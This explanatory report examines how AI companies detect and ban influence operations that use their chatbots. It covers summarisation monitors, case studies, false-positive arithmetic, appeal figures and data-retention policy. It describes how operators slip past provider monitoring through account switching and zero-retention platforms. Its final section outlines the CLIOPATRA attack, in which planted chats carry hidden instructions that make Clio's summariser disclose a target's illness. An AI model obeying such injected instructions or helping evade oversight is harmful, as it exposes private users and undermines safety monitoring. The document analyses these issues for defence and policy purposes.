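Hierarchical summarisation condenses a user's activity in two stages. A model first summarises each request and reply, which may be as long as a book, in a few hundred tokens (words or parts of words), noting what the user intended, what happened in the real world and which languages appeared. The model then reads hundreds of these summaries together and writes a report on the user's overall activity, citing particular conversations. It also rates how harmful the activity is, which determines whether a person reviews it.

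The reviewer reads the report first. If it seems to describe a violation, the reviewer reads the conversations it cites and a random sample of the user's other prompts. The random sample is a useful check because the model selected the cited conversations, which might be unrepresentative.

Anthropic's staff compared summaries of single interactions with the originals and judged 96 percent of the summaries accurate enough, and 98 percent complete enough, to assess harm. Sumers and colleagues say the user-level reports were also highly reliable, but give no figure for them. An error in those reports would matter more, because a user's purpose often has to be inferred.

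Anthropic built the method for computer use, a feature launched in October 2024 that lets Claude operate a desktop computer. The monitor flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, although its instructions did not mention them. Apart from known testers' activity, the most harmful behaviour it found was a small amount of advertising spam on online marketplaces. Anthropic therefore tested the method on real traffic, but not on a political campaign.

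The method should be useful against an operator who drafts comments on Monday and asks for a report to the client on Friday, since one summary would cover both. It would be less useful against someone who keeps changing accounts, as the Bangladeshi operator did, because each account would have its own summary unless Anthropic had already linked the accounts.

### From research to real investigations

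In April 2025 Anthropic reported its first influence case, a commercial service that ran more than 100 fake accounts on X and Facebook for clients in several countries. Claude wrote comments for the accounts and decided whether each should like, share, answer or ignore a post. Anthropic credited Clio, hierarchical summarisation and classifiers with helping it detect, investigate and ban the accounts in this case and others. It did not say which method raised the first alert, so the case doesn't show how well each one worked.

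Anthropic has since disclosed less about its tools. In its September 2026 report, it says that planning a campaign, choosing targets and writing material produce signals its systems can detect, but it doesn't mention Clio or hierarchical summarisation when describing the nine influence cases. OpenAI's case reports likewise contain more about what investigators found than about the software that alerted them. The accuracy figures for both of Anthropic's methods come from 2024 models, and newer models may well do better.

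### How Anthropic found nine operations

Of the nine influence operations in its September 2026 report, Anthropic says it found seven through its own work and two after outside tips.

| How Anthropic describes the discovery | Operations | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Tip from INPACT's All Eyes on Wagner project | Radio Lengo Songo | 1 |
| Tip from OpenAI | Kenyan political posts | 1 |
| Internal detections | Malaysian election platform; Russian state media | 2 |
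| Internal investigations | Iranian state institutions; pro-Awami League fake news; exiled Iranian opposition; campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood | 4 |
| Ongoing investigations into influence operations in the region | LKM Company | 1 |

The count shows that Anthropic can find very different operations without a tip about the particular account, including one run by a French advertising agency and another by a lone programmer in Bangladesh. It also shows that outsiders can alert the company to accounts it has not yet acted on.

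The nine published cases do not show that Anthropic's own systems catch seven in nine operations, because that rate also depends on how many operations used Claude without anyone noticing. Even if the nine were a random sample of all the cases the company had found, a 95 percent confidence interval for the share that began with tips would run from about 3 to 60 percent.

"Internal detections" presumably means alerts from software, but an "internal investigation" could start with an alert, an analyst's hunch or a newspaper article. Anthropic found LKM's account while already investigating influence operations, and it doesn't say what prompted that investigation. Some of the seven may therefore have depended partly on information from outsiders.

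### Following a lead: "No Bell"

OpenAI began investigating "No Bell", the operation aimed at Africa, after a lead from Meta. OpenAI does not say what the lead contained. The investigation ended with a ban on one ChatGPT account that was probably operated from Russia.

The user wrote social media posts and long opinion articles that mostly praised Russia and criticised Ukraine, Britain and the United States. One article argued that Angola's president should win the Nobel Peace Prize. Readers could not have known the motive, but the user told ChatGPT that this was meant to antagonise Donald Trump's team, which gave the operation its name.

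OpenAI then looked for the material online. Some of the posts appeared on Facebook Pages that posed as news outlets in South Africa, Ghana, Kenya and Angola. A few of the Pages displayed their managers' locations, which included Russia and Ukraine. One, "Kenya Watchtower", had previously been called "Farmtown5", so the operators had probably acquired it from an unrelated supplier.

The long articles appeared on African news websites, many under the name Dr Manuel Godsin. His biography listed a doctorate from the University of Bergen in Norway and a job at the "International Centre for Political and Strategic Studies". According to the newsletter *Africa Confidential*, no such person existed. OpenAI searched Norway's national research archive and the university library's catalogue and found no trace of him. The photograph published as his also appeared on an old profile of a law student in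 St Petersburg.

OpenAI found 53 articles under Godsin's name and no credible sign that he was real. A gap in a library catalogue is weak evidence by itself, but the borrowed photograph makes an innocent explanation unlikely.

The false name and the ChatGPT account are separate pieces of evidence, linked by matching text. The clearest published example is the garbled article on the Ghanaian news site, because OpenAI had the original, which included the dash missing from the published version. OpenAI does not claim that ChatGPT wrote all 53 articles, and some may have come from a person or another model. The user also experimented with Google's Gemini, asking ChatGPT for prompts to give it and for changes to an image that Gemini had apparently made. That image became the banner of another Page about Kenya.

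Meta banned the Pages. It had supplied the first lead, so it may already have known about some of them, but OpenAI could add what the user had said about the campaign's purpose.

### What matching text can prove

A match is stronger evidence if the model produced the text before it appeared in public. Anyone can paste a published article into a chatbot, so a later match may only mean that the user had read the article. In "Trolling Stone", a user edited an article with ChatGPT the day before news sites published it, which makes that explanation much less likely.

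A match also doesn't show how the text got from the model to the post. In "Fish Food", the main user gave ChatGPT an article accusing Germany of building an influence network in Moldova and asked for comments about it. Three Telegram channels posted three of the comments, each with a link to the article. OpenAI could not establish how the comments reached the channels. The user may have controlled the channels or passed the text to someone who did.

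Editing makes it harder to match published text to a model's output. When Anthropic investigated accounts that supplied Russian state media, it found one post on Sputnik Moldova's Telegram channel that matched Claude's output, and headlines on RIA Novosti that differed slightly from it. Anthropic could not determine what share of the outlets' material had passed through Claude. Exact matches therefore show only the minimum amount of published material that came from a model, especially when an operation employs professional editors.

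### Deciding whom to ban

A provider can ban an account without knowing who runs it. OpenAI banned the "Tech and Tariffs" accounts although it could not name the institution behind them. Attribution matters more when a provider wants to exclude a whole organisation, as Anthropic did with LKM. If Anthropic had banned only the account, another LKM employee could have continued the work without violating the ban.

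Providers may be confident about one part of an attribution and unsure of another. Anthropic linked one operation, which tried to recruit Uyghurs in Syria, to the Chinese government's interests, but had low confidence that the user was a contractor rather than an employee of state security. OpenAI noticed that an X account in "Tech and Tariffs" had shared images of the Philippine president that an earlier Chinese operation had used. It decided this was not enough to establish a connection, since unrelated accounts can copy an image.

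A model's refusal does not necessarily lead to a ban. The user in the Takaichi case still had access to ChatGPT two weeks after it refused to help plan the campaign, and returned with a status report. If OpenAI had banned the account after the first request, it might never have seen the report. But waiting can also give an operator more time to use the model, so investigators have to weigh what they may learn against how much they may help the operation.

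### New rules and shared evidence

After a ban, a provider can turn what it learned into an automated rule. Anthropic says it built new detection around the behavioural signatures of five of the nine operations: Radio Lengo Songo, LKM, the Bangladeshi fake news, the Kenyan posts and the campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood. Such a rule can act on a new account without waiting for another tip. Operators could easily avoid a rule that matches only identical text, but a looser rule would match more innocent users.

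Providers often share indicators, which are details that another company can look up in its own records. Anthropic shares indicators such as website domains, social media handles, server addresses and code repositories. It alters some web addresses, for example by writing "hXXps", so that nobody opens them by accident. For LKM, it published a sample of the sites and accounts and offered a full list.

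A description of an operator's methods can stay useful for longer than indicators, which help only while the operator keeps using the same sites and accounts. In June 2025, OpenAI published a table of the methods used in a fake job-application scheme, sorted by the categories of the "LLM ATT&CK Framework", a standard vocabulary for the misuse of language models. One entry described the automated production of false résumés, which another provider could look for without knowing any of the accounts involved.

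Some of the most useful exchanges are simple tips, like those that started the "No Bell" and Kenyan investigations. The recipient still has to investigate, because a tip based on one company's records may not justify a ban by another.

Anthropic says it shared indicators from several cases with "industry and research partners", and from the Bangladeshi case with the platforms that carried the videos. It also shares intelligence with authorities when it considers this appropriate. OpenAI shared information about both of its October 2026 cases with the relevant authorities, according to Bot Mutiny.

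These accounts describe direct contact between organisations, and Anthropic names no formal body or agreement for sharing evidence in its nine case descriptions. Three US agencies issued a more formal warning, a joint advisory on distillation, but it was about copying AI models. A small news site is unlikely to be anyone's regular partner, so a public report may be its only warning. Once OpenAI had published the name Manuel Godsin, any editor in Africa could search their archive for it.

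## How many innocent users would detection flag?

A rule built from one operator's habits will also match some innocent users who share them. Tightening the rule excludes many of these users, but influence operators are so rare among a provider's customers that even a strict rule can flag mostly innocent accounts.

### When almost every account is innocent

The base rate is the share of all accounts that really belong to influence operations. A screen's detection rate is the share of those accounts that it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of innocent accounts that it flags by mistake. Together they determine precision, the share of flagged accounts that really belong to influence operations:

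precision = (base rate × detection rate) ÷ (base rate × detection rate + (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate)

Suppose a provider has 10 million accounts, and operators run 500 of them. Its screen catches 80 percent of the operators' accounts and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the others. These numbers are invented, but they are favorable to the screen. It flags 400 operators' accounts and about 10,000 innocent ones, so its precision is just under 4 percent. If the provider banned every flagged account, it would ban about 25 innocent accounts for each operator's account.

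If staff review each flag and uphold 90 percent of the correct ones and 1 percent of the false ones, 360 operators' accounts and 100 innocent ones remain flagged, a precision of 78 percent. Staff would have to look into 10,400 accounts, nearly all of them innocent, and read some of the users' chats. At 15 minutes an account, the work would take 2,600 hours. The provider would still miss 140 of the 500 operators' accounts.

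The result depends heavily on the base rate, as the same screen and the same reviewers show when the number of operators changes:

| Operators' accounts among 10 million | Correct flags | False flags | Precision before review | Precision after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40 | 10,000 | 0.4% | 26% |
| 500 | 400 | 10,000 | 3.8% | 78% |
| 5,000 | 4,000 | 10,000 | 29% | 97% |
| 50,000 | 40,000 | 9,950 | 80% | 99.7% |

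A provider can raise the base rate by screening a smaller pool. If 100,000 recently created accounts that write about an election contained 250 of the operators' 500 accounts, the same error rates would give 200 correct flags and 100 false ones. But the provider would not screen the other 250. The false-positive rate would probably rise too, because the smaller pool would contain many honest campaigners.

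The reviewers' 1 percent error rate is also optimistic, because they read the same requests that the classifier wrongly flagged, and those requests may look suspicious to a person too. If reviewers upheld 10 percent of the false flags, 1,000 innocent accounts would remain flagged and precision would fall to 26 percent.

Accuracy, the share of all accounts a screen judges correctly, hides this problem. The screen in the example is 99.9 percent accurate, but a useless screen that flagged nobody would be 99.995 percent accurate. Social media companies' figures show the same effect. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compares what eight large platforms reported under EU law about their automated moderation. YouTube reported 98.9 percent accuracy for users' content, with a detection rate of 0.15 percent. Facebook's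 accuracy rounded to 100 percent, although its automated moderation caught only 52 percent of what it should have.

A false-positive rate also depends on whether it counts conversations or users. The monitor that Brown and colleagues tested wrongly refused a request in 1.47 percent of innocent conversations. If its mistakes were independent, someone who had 50 conversations a month would have about an even chance of at least one wrongful refusal. Running several screens also increases the number of innocent users flagged. Anthropic can run several classifiers on a conversation at once, each looking for a different harm, according to its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026). Ten screens that each wrongly flagged a different 0.1 percent of innocent users would flag 1 percent between them, or 100,000 of the 10 million.

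### Who looks like an operator

Some innocent users are more likely to be flagged than others. Suppose that 200,000 of the 10 million users do legitimate work that resembles an influence operation, and that the screen wrongly flags 4 percent of them but only 0.02 percent of everyone else. The overall false-positive rate is still about 0.1 percent, but those 200,000 users would receive four-fifths of the false flags, and each would be 200 times as likely as any other innocent user to be flagged.

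Detection would flag innocent users such as marketing agencies, campaign staff, translators and journalists, because their ordinary work involves bulk requests, repeated slogans, mixed languages or leaked documents. It would also flag people who study propaganda and ask a model to write an example of it.

People who use VPNs for safety can also be flagged, because their network address can change country from one day to the next. 凤凰网's *ChatGPT突现封号风波，200美元Pro用户也遭殃* (2026), from a Chinese news site, describes a paying ChatGPT user who lost his account that November and suspected the cause was connecting through VPN servers in different regions. He belonged to OpenAI's access programme for cybersecurity work and protected his account with a physical security key. OpenAI replied publicly but gave no reason, so his explanation remains a guess.

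Whether a flag is false depends on which rule the provider is enforcing. Most of the election activity that Anthropic removed before the 2024 US vote was ordinary campaigning, so a campaign worker could have broken a rule without running an influence operation. Anthropic also lists opening an account from an unsupported location as grounds for a ban, whatever the person used Claude for.

### Fifty posts for a minister or a shop

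Political deception may differ little from routine marketing. The Kenyan user used the same 50-post template for both politics and retail brands. The political posts carried hashtags such as #PowerReliefKE, and some claimed that the opposition coalition was falling apart before the 2027 election. The retail work used the marketing names "SHANKI" and "Elkins Marketer". In several sessions, Claude delivered the posts in a small interactive tool with a button that copied them all.

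A rule that matched the template might also flag other agencies. Anthropic says agencies in Kenya commonly pay local influencers to manipulate narratives. An agency that openly hired influencers to advertise a supermarket could order 50 posts on the same template, with the same link in every fifth one.

The user's instruction to make the posts look like spontaneous public comment is a better clue. But the retail work was also deceptive, since it presented a promotional message as posts by ordinary people. The instruction therefore helps distinguish disguised marketing from open marketing, but not political work from retail work. To do that, a screen must also consider the subject, but an honest volunteer for the governing coalition would write about the same electricity prices with the same hashtags.

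Anthropic could go further than a reviewer who saw only the prompts, because it also found clusters of inauthentic accounts promoting the minister on X. It still did not learn who the user was or which organisation was responsible. It found no government involvement and considered it only plausible that the campaign was aligned with the ruling coalition.

### Four accounts at a news desk

The four accounts that supplied Russian state media did much of the same work as an international news desk. A former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova had Claude turn Romanian and Moldovan news, polling data and opposition posts into articles in Russian. A contractor had Claude write up material from Telegram in Latin American Spanish for Sputnik's Spanish service. An employee of a state-owned outlet asked for tickers, screen captions, voice-over scripts and short headlines. Without the outlets' names,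 these are requests for translation and sub-editing, and an independent reporter covering the Moldovan election would have made many of them.

Some of the work went beyond editing. One user linked to the operation produced claims that Claude marked as unverified, then told Claude to remove the warnings and present everything as confirmed. Before Moldova's parliamentary election in September 2025, the former editor amplified fabricated and defamatory claims about President Maia Sandu. The same stories appeared in one outlet after another to make readers think several newsrooms had confirmed them independently.

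A chat record would show only the instruction to remove the warnings, and even that can be innocent. An editor who has checked a claim with two witnesses may reasonably tell a model to stop calling it unverified. To judge whether the instruction was innocent, a reviewer has to find out if the claim is true, which may take far longer than 15 minutes.

The number of false positives also depends on how a company defines an influence operation. The contractor's work would qualify even under OpenAI's stricter definition, because some of it went to a supposedly independent Telegram channel. Captions for a broadcaster that audiences know to be Russian fit Anthropic's wider definition more easily, so flagging a user for them could be correct at Anthropic but a false positive at OpenAI.

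### Bans, appeals and reversals

Anthropic publishes half-yearly totals of bans, appeals and successful appeals, which are the closest thing to public evidence of mistaken bans. It banned 1.1 million accounts in the second half of 2024 (Anthropic, 2025). The reported total fell to 690,000 in the first half of 2025 and rose to 1.45 million in the second half. It reached 11.4 million in the first half of 2026 (Anthropic, 2026).

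| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

Bans rose almost eightfold between the last two periods, while successful appeals rose about 25-fold. The totals don't show whether Anthropic made more mistakes as it banned more accounts, whether it became more willing to reverse bans, or whether more innocent users learned how to appeal.

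They also don't give an error rate. The 42,000 reversals are 0.4 percent of the bans, but only 3.5 percent of banned accounts appealed, and some innocent users presumably gave up or opened a new account. If unappealed bans were wrong as often as appealed ones, about 1.2 million of the 11.4 million bans would have been mistakes. That figure is almost certainly too high, since a reseller with 20,000 fraudulent accounts has little reason to contest each ban. The true number is probably between 42,000 and 1.2 million.

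The totals also cover bans for every reason, and Anthropic does not break them down. Influence operations are probably a tiny part of them, and the Bangladeshi operator's 29 accounts would be too few to change the rounded figures.

OpenAI's main public page on enforcement, *Trust & transparency*, has figures for government requests and child-safety reports but no totals for bans or appeals. It links to the company's reports under the EU's Digital Services Act. According to the European Commission, that law requires services to report the accuracy and error rate of their automated moderation.

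These EU reports have a narrow scope. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* lists ChatGPT among the services covered, but not the API. OpenAI also counts warnings as suspensions, so its suspension figures include more than bans. Anthropic's report for May to December 2025 covers only certain features of Claude.ai. Mistakes about influence operations might be much more or less common than other moderation mistakes on these services, so an overall error rate would not show how frequent they are.

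Social media companies reverse a far higher share of contested decisions. Maynard calculates from official EU data that large platforms and search engines reversed their decisions in 39.1 percent of the complaints they resolved in the second half of 2025, and calls this the closest thing to a self-graded error rate. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports almost 50 million reversals over two years. Both figures include decisions about single posts, so they are a poor guide to how often an AI company bans the wrong customer. They do show that even companies with years of experience moderating at large scale still make a great many mistakes.

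### Mistakes on record

In the best-documented wrongful ban, OpenAI closed the account of @log4j, a security researcher, on 23 October 2026 for "cyber abuse". The researcher, who also lost about $500 of credit, had used OpenAI's tools to study the software in a Samsung television at home and had published the work two days before the ban. Eleven days after the ban, OpenAI restored access and apologised for an incorrect deactivation, as the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reported in *禁令解封！拆自家电视被封号，11天后OpenAI低头道歉，Anthropic不听* (2026). In the meantime, an OpenAI researcher had said that such blocks were mostly accidents, because the boundary was hard to draw.

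Studying a device's software resembles hacking, just as studying propaganda resembles producing it. This researcher also had an audience, and OpenAI's staff joined the public argument that the ban caused. A graduate student with no followers, banned over a collection of Russian slogans, would have to rely on the appeal form.

Some wrongful suspensions are unrelated to what users wrote. On 5 June 2026, OpenAI acknowledged in a status notice that a fault had caused "some user accounts to be incorrectly suspended" (reproduced in Pingoru's *OpenAI incident*, 2026). OpenAI did not attribute the fault to misuse detection in the notice.

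Afterwards, in the OpenAI forum thread *Banned for no reason, terrible support*, Madbaron (2026) complained that people who had waited got their accounts back, whereas an immediate appeal had ended in a final refusal without any person looking at it. OpenAI's support staff replied that the company had banned this account a day before the mass error and that specialists had reviewed it by hand. Outsiders cannot tell who was right. But support staff also confirmed that they could not reverse a final decision or start a second review, so a mistake in the first review may be permanent.

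OpenAI "may" give a banned user details and reasons, according to its *Transparency & content moderation* (2026). Users who do not know why they were banned can hardly explain why their activity was innocent. Outside review is also difficult. Appeals Centre Europe settles disputes between users and social media platforms out of court. Its *Transparency Report* (2026) found that in the vast majority of suspension cases, the platforms could not or would not supply the content the centre needed to reach an independent view.

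None of these users is known to have lost an account on suspicion of running an influence operation. Such mistakes may be rare, or the people affected may never have learned the reason.

### The missing error rates

In their threat reports and on their main enforcement pages, OpenAI and Anthropic do not give their false-positive or detection rates for influence operations, the precision of their flags before or after human review, or the number of people they have wrongly banned as covert operators, so outsiders cannot replace the invented numbers in the example with real ones.

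Precision would be the easiest to measure. A provider could have experienced investigators review a random sample of flagged accounts without knowing why the software had flagged them. The detection rate is much harder to measure because it depends on operations that nobody has noticed. In the example, the screen misses 100 operators' accounts among almost 10 million unflagged ones, so a random sample of 10,000 unflagged accounts would contain, on average, only 0.1 operators' accounts. A provider could instead have its own staff run mock operations and count how many the screen caught, though this would measure performance only against methods the staff had thought of.

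Error rates by language are missing too. EU law requires the largest social media platforms to report the accuracy of their automated moderation in each of the EU's 24 official languages. Trujillo and colleagues found that only Facebook and Instagram covered all 24. X covered seven, and Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported by country instead. The requirement also doesn't extend to Bengali, Persian or Russian, which operators have used for much of the material that AI companies have exposed.

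Anthropic's multilingual test of Clio does not fill this gap, because a screen can identify a topic equally well in two languages and still flag innocent users more often in one of them. A rule modelled on the Bangladeshi operator, for example, might work well if the provider could test it on thousands of innocent Bengali accounts, but with only a few dozen, the provider could mistake ordinary features of Bengali political writing for signs of the operation.

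### Weighing a wrongful ban against a missed operation

Whether a precision of 4 percent or 78 percent is good enough depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. Let B be the harm that a provider prevents by banning an operator's account, and C the harm it causes by banning an innocent one. Banning a flagged account does more good than harm, on average, if

precision > C ÷ (B + C)

At the 3.8 percent precision of the unreviewed flags, a ban would be worthwhile only if B were at least 25 times C. After the review, B would need to be only about 0.3 times C.

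Anthropic found that most of the content it discovered drew little or no authentic engagement, so missing a typical operation may do little damage. The widest authentic reach came from state media, which already had audiences. A provider that sets its detection threshold based on the worst operation will ban too many innocent users in order to stop campaigns that hardly anyone would have seen.

A wrongful ban may waste a casual user's afternoon, but it may also take away a translator's income or silence a campaign volunteer in the week before an election. Providers can reduce the harm by letting banned users retrieve their data. Anthropic lets people with banned individual accounts log in to export theirs, whereas some users banned by OpenAI in November 2026 said they had lost access to notes and diaries.

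A provider can also choose a milder response when the evidence is weak. OpenAI's options include warnings and limits on access. A mistaken warning harms an innocent user much less than a mistaken ban, so a provider can justify sending warnings at a lower precision. But a warning also tells a real operator which behaviour to change.

Publishing a name requires the strongest evidence. A company accused of running propaganda can deny it publicly, as the Burke Institute did, but if the accusation were false, a successful appeal to a support desk would not repair the company's reputation.

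Some operators try to exploit the enforcement system. The China-based user who tried to recruit Uyghurs in Syria also planned to have many accounts report Uyghur journalists abroad at the same time, a common way to get a social media account suspended. An influence operation could use the same tactic against its critics if a model provider gave much weight to the number of complaints.

### Acting on groups of accounts

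A provider can reduce false alarms by waiting until several linked accounts look suspicious. Suppose the operators' 500 accounts belong to 50 operations with ten accounts each, and the innocent accounts also fall into groups of ten. The provider investigates a group only if the screen flags at least three of its members. With a detection rate of 80 percent, it would almost certainly notice all 50 operations. If mistakes about innocent accounts were independent, the chance of wrongly flagging three or more accounts in one innocent group would be about one in eight million. A million innocent groups would probably produce no false alarms.

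That is a strong argument for acting on groups, but innocent people coordinate too, so mistakes about them are not independent. A screen that wrongly flags one of ten colleagues at a marketing agency will probably flag the rest. In the extreme case, the same 10,000 false flags would fall on 1,000 complete groups of ten. The provider would then have flagged 50 operations and 1,000 innocent organisations, a precision of just under 5 percent, which is hardly better than before.

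Detection can also flag innocent users by mistakenly linking them to other accounts. In the November 2026 bans, according to 凤凰网, one paying user learned that OpenAI had connected him to an account it had closed earlier. He denied ever having another account, and OpenAI rejected his appeal about an hour after he sent it. 新浪网's *突然大规模封号，ChatGPT回应* (2026) reports that the bans fell most heavily on accounts registered in bulk, accounts sharing a payment card or device, and resellers, and that many users said they had done nothing except appear connected to someone else. These complaints are unconfirmed, and some of the users may have broken the rules. But a shared card can link a family or a small office to a stranger's misconduct.

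When a provider acts against a whole organisation, one mistake affects everyone in it. Anthropic once cut off Belo, a financial technology company, and more than 60 employees lost access to Claude. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* reports that the company received a vague message about a breach of the usage policy and a link to an online form. NDTV reports that employees lost the use of their integrations and conversation histories. Anthropic restored access about 15 hours later, according to Particle.news' *Anthropic Reinstates Belo After 15-Hour Claude Lockout Flagged as False Positive*, and a Belo executive called the suspension a false positive.

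Another customer's complaint, *Anthropic bans orgs without warning*, argues that any careless or resentful employee could cause a whole business to lose access. That customer's separate API account kept working and incurring bills, but its administrators could no longer log in to see them. Such a ban could lock out the people best placed to investigate a colleague while leaving the colleague's software running.

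A safer approach is to use group membership to decide whose records to examine, and to require some evidence about each member before banning them. In the Russian drone-software case, this would have spared the eight accounts that had done only ordinary freelance work. It is less suited to a company like LKM, which ran its fake news sites alongside a genuine advertising business. Checking each employee there would protect those who only bought advertising space, but it would give the others time to move the work to a colleague's account.

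## What does detection cost in privacy?

Somebody has to read what each LKM employee asked the model before the provider can clear one and ban another. Detection therefore intrudes on innocent people even when the provider makes the right decision. In the example of a service with 10 million accounts, reviewers would look into about 10,000 innocent accounts to find 400 that belonged to operators. To make these reviews possible, the provider would also have to store conversations from all 10 million accounts.

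Conversations with a chatbot can be more revealing than social media posts because people don't write them for an audience. Stray personal questions help investigators identify an operator, but similar questions in an innocent user's account would reveal an illness, a debt or a political opinion.

### What providers keep, and for how long

API providers usually store business customers' text for 30 days. OpenAI's abuse-monitoring logs can include prompts, replies and classifier results. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* sets a similar limit. In *Azure OpenAI Data Retention Privacy 2025*, Singh (2025), a Microsoft employee answering a customer on the company's support forum, gave 30 days for OpenAI's models on Microsoft's cloud.

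Consumer chats can last much longer because they stay in the user's history. In *How long do you store my data?*, Anthropic promises to remove a conversation from storage within 30 days after the user deletes it. OpenAI makes a similar promise in its privacy policy, as reproduced by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks such documents.

| Service | How long the provider keeps prompts and replies | Main exceptions |
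|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, consumer | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | Fraud, abuse, security, legal duties |
| Claude, consumer | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | Longer if the user allows training |
| OpenAI API | Up to 30 days | Legal duties, protection from harm |
| Claude API, most models | Up to 30 days | Legal duties, enforcement of rules |
| Claude API, Fable and Mythos models | At least 30 days | Safety investigations, legal duties; temporary zero retention for some customers |
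| Azure OpenAI (2025) | Up to 30 days | No storage for customers with modified monitoring |
| OpenAI API, zero data retention | No storage | Possible child abuse images, severe risks |
| Claude API, zero data retention | No storage after the reply | Legal duties, misuse |

A flag can extend these retention periods. Under an older version of its policy, Anthropic could keep flagged consumer prompts for up to two years and classifier scores for seven. A false positive could therefore have kept an innocent person's chat on file long after Anthropic would otherwise have deleted it.

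A 30-day log can capture some of the patterns that expose an operation, but it is too short to reconstruct a long campaign. The user in the Takaichi case asked for a plan and submitted a status report about two weeks later, so a 30-day log would have held both. The "Bogus Bylines" articles, however, appeared over 15 months, and an investigator with only the last month of text could not have matched the earlier ones to a model's output. Short retention may be one reason most published cases involve chat accounts, whose histories go back further.

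Companies also limit who may read what they store. Under Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, no employee can by default read the conversations of business customers who use its most capable models. A small group of approved reviewers can open a conversation if, for example, automated systems flag it. A log that the reviewers cannot alter records each access. These controls are sensible, but the policy doesn't give the number of conversations that reviewers open, so customers cannot tell how rare such access is.

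### Detection under zero data retention

Zero data retention leaves the provider with much less data to investigate. Anthropic's *API and data retention* allows the company to store text under such an agreement only to comply with the law or combat misuse. Customers need approval for zero data retention, and OpenAI also makes those who have it responsible for ensuring that their own users follow its rules.

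The provider can still check each request as it arrives. Under these agreements, Anthropic discards the text but keeps the results of its safety classifiers. It could therefore notice that one customer had triggered hundreds of warnings, but its investigators could not go back and read the text that triggered them.

If a screen discards each request before reading the next, what it catches depends on the operator's habits. The person behind "Deadshot", a campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood, supplied the same mission file in hundreds of sessions, so checking any one of those sessions might have detected the campaign. LKM's requests were suspicious largely because the same customer wanted opposite versions of the same story, which the screen would miss because it can't compare requests.

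Anthropic ended zero retention for its most capable models on 9 June 2026, arguing that some misuse becomes visible only across many requests. Its examples were espionage, data extortion and attempts to defeat a model's safeguards by sending hundreds of slightly different prompts. The argument applies equally well to influence operations, though they were not among Anthropic's examples.

In August, by contrast, OpenAI backed zero data retention. *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledges that OpenAI's existing checks under zero retention examine one interaction at a time, and previews Private Safety Processing, a system that looks for patterns across several. The text of these interactions stays in storage that the customer controls, or on OpenAI's servers under the customer's encryption keys. Software examines the text and sends OpenAI only the type and severity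 of any problem. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported that OpenAI was testing the system with early customers.

Anthropic announced something similar the following month, as The Stack reported. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system in which logs stay in the customer's cloud account and Anthropic's software searches them for signs of serious misuse. The software sends any warning to the customer, whose staff decide what to do. Until the system is ready, eligible customers can have zero retention for their internal business applications, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*.

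Both systems suit a bank that wants to know if an employee or a thief is misusing its account, but they are much less suited to investigating a dishonest customer. If LKM had used Anthropic's new system, the warning about its fake news sites would have gone to LKM. OpenAI would receive a signal it could act on, but its staff could not see the text and so could not search the web for matching posts. OpenAI also reserves the right to withdraw zero retention from a customer to investigate severe risks, but it has to notify the customer in writing first, which would give an operator time to leave.

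Neither company is likely to approve an obvious propaganda firm. An operator could more easily subscribe to an approved software company's product and send requests through that company's account.

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that biological researchers linked to foreign states had used Claude through a platform that hid the content of their requests with a zero-retention service. In May, Anthropic's classifier had blocked a request for help with a grant application that proposed making the chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. Investigators traced the request to the platform, which served dozens of life scientists in countries where Claude is unavailable and routed its traffic through the United States. Anthropic banned the accounts it could identify, but the platform's users continued to reach Claude through partners with zero retention.

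Anthropic concluded that "ZDR abuse", the misuse of zero data retention, was one of several methods that state-linked researchers routinely used to avoid its controls. The case shows that people with something to hide value zero retention, but also that a provider can find them without abolishing it. A check on a single request flagged the activity, and the platform's developers had also used Claude through ordinary accounts, where Anthropic could see their work. Anthropic also had an interest in defending its 30-day rule, a commercial policy that many customers objected to. It did not report a comparable case involving an influence operation.

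### Studying groups instead of individuals

A provider can learn much about how people use its model without showing anyone a conversation. Tamkin and colleagues describe four ways that Clio, Anthropic's tool for grouping similar conversations, protects users. A model summarizes each conversation and leaves out private details. Clio discards any cluster with too few accounts or conversations. The model also leaves out private details when it describes a cluster, and another model then removes any description that still contains them. In a test on 5,000 conversations, no cluster that reached analysts contained private information.

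Minimum cluster sizes and redaction can greatly reduce accidental leaks. In *CanaryBench*, Mehta (2026) planted invented email addresses, phone numbers and other traceable strings in 3,000 artificial conversations. When cluster descriptions quoted examples from the conversations, 50 of the 52 clusters that contained a planted string leaked one. Publishing only clusters of at least 25 conversations and deleting anything that looked like an identifier reduced the leaks to zero, but also cut the number of published clusters from 54 to 32.

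The lost clusters matter for detection because a small influence operation, such as the Bangladeshi one, would probably be in one of them.

Deliberate attacks are harder to stop. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, tried to extract a person's illness from a local copy of Clio. They used public chats mixed with invented medical ones, and assumed that the attacker knew the target's age, gender and one symptom. The attack worked as follows:

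1. The attacker submits 49 chats that mention the known details, so that Clio is likely to group them with the target's chat. With the target's chat, the cluster reaches the minimum size of 50.
2. Instructions hidden in the planted chats tell the model to name the target's disease when it describes the cluster.
3. The attacker searches the published descriptions for the known details and reads the disease beside them.

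With Claude models and a sample of 1,000 chats, the best version of the attack found the right disease for 39 percent of targets, compared with 22 percent for an educated guess. In a larger test, with 100,000 chats and an attacker who knew five symptoms, a version that guessed only when it found a match found the right disease for 2 percent of targets and gave no wrong answers. In a separate test across four families of models, Clio's final privacy check caught none of the 163 leaking descriptions.

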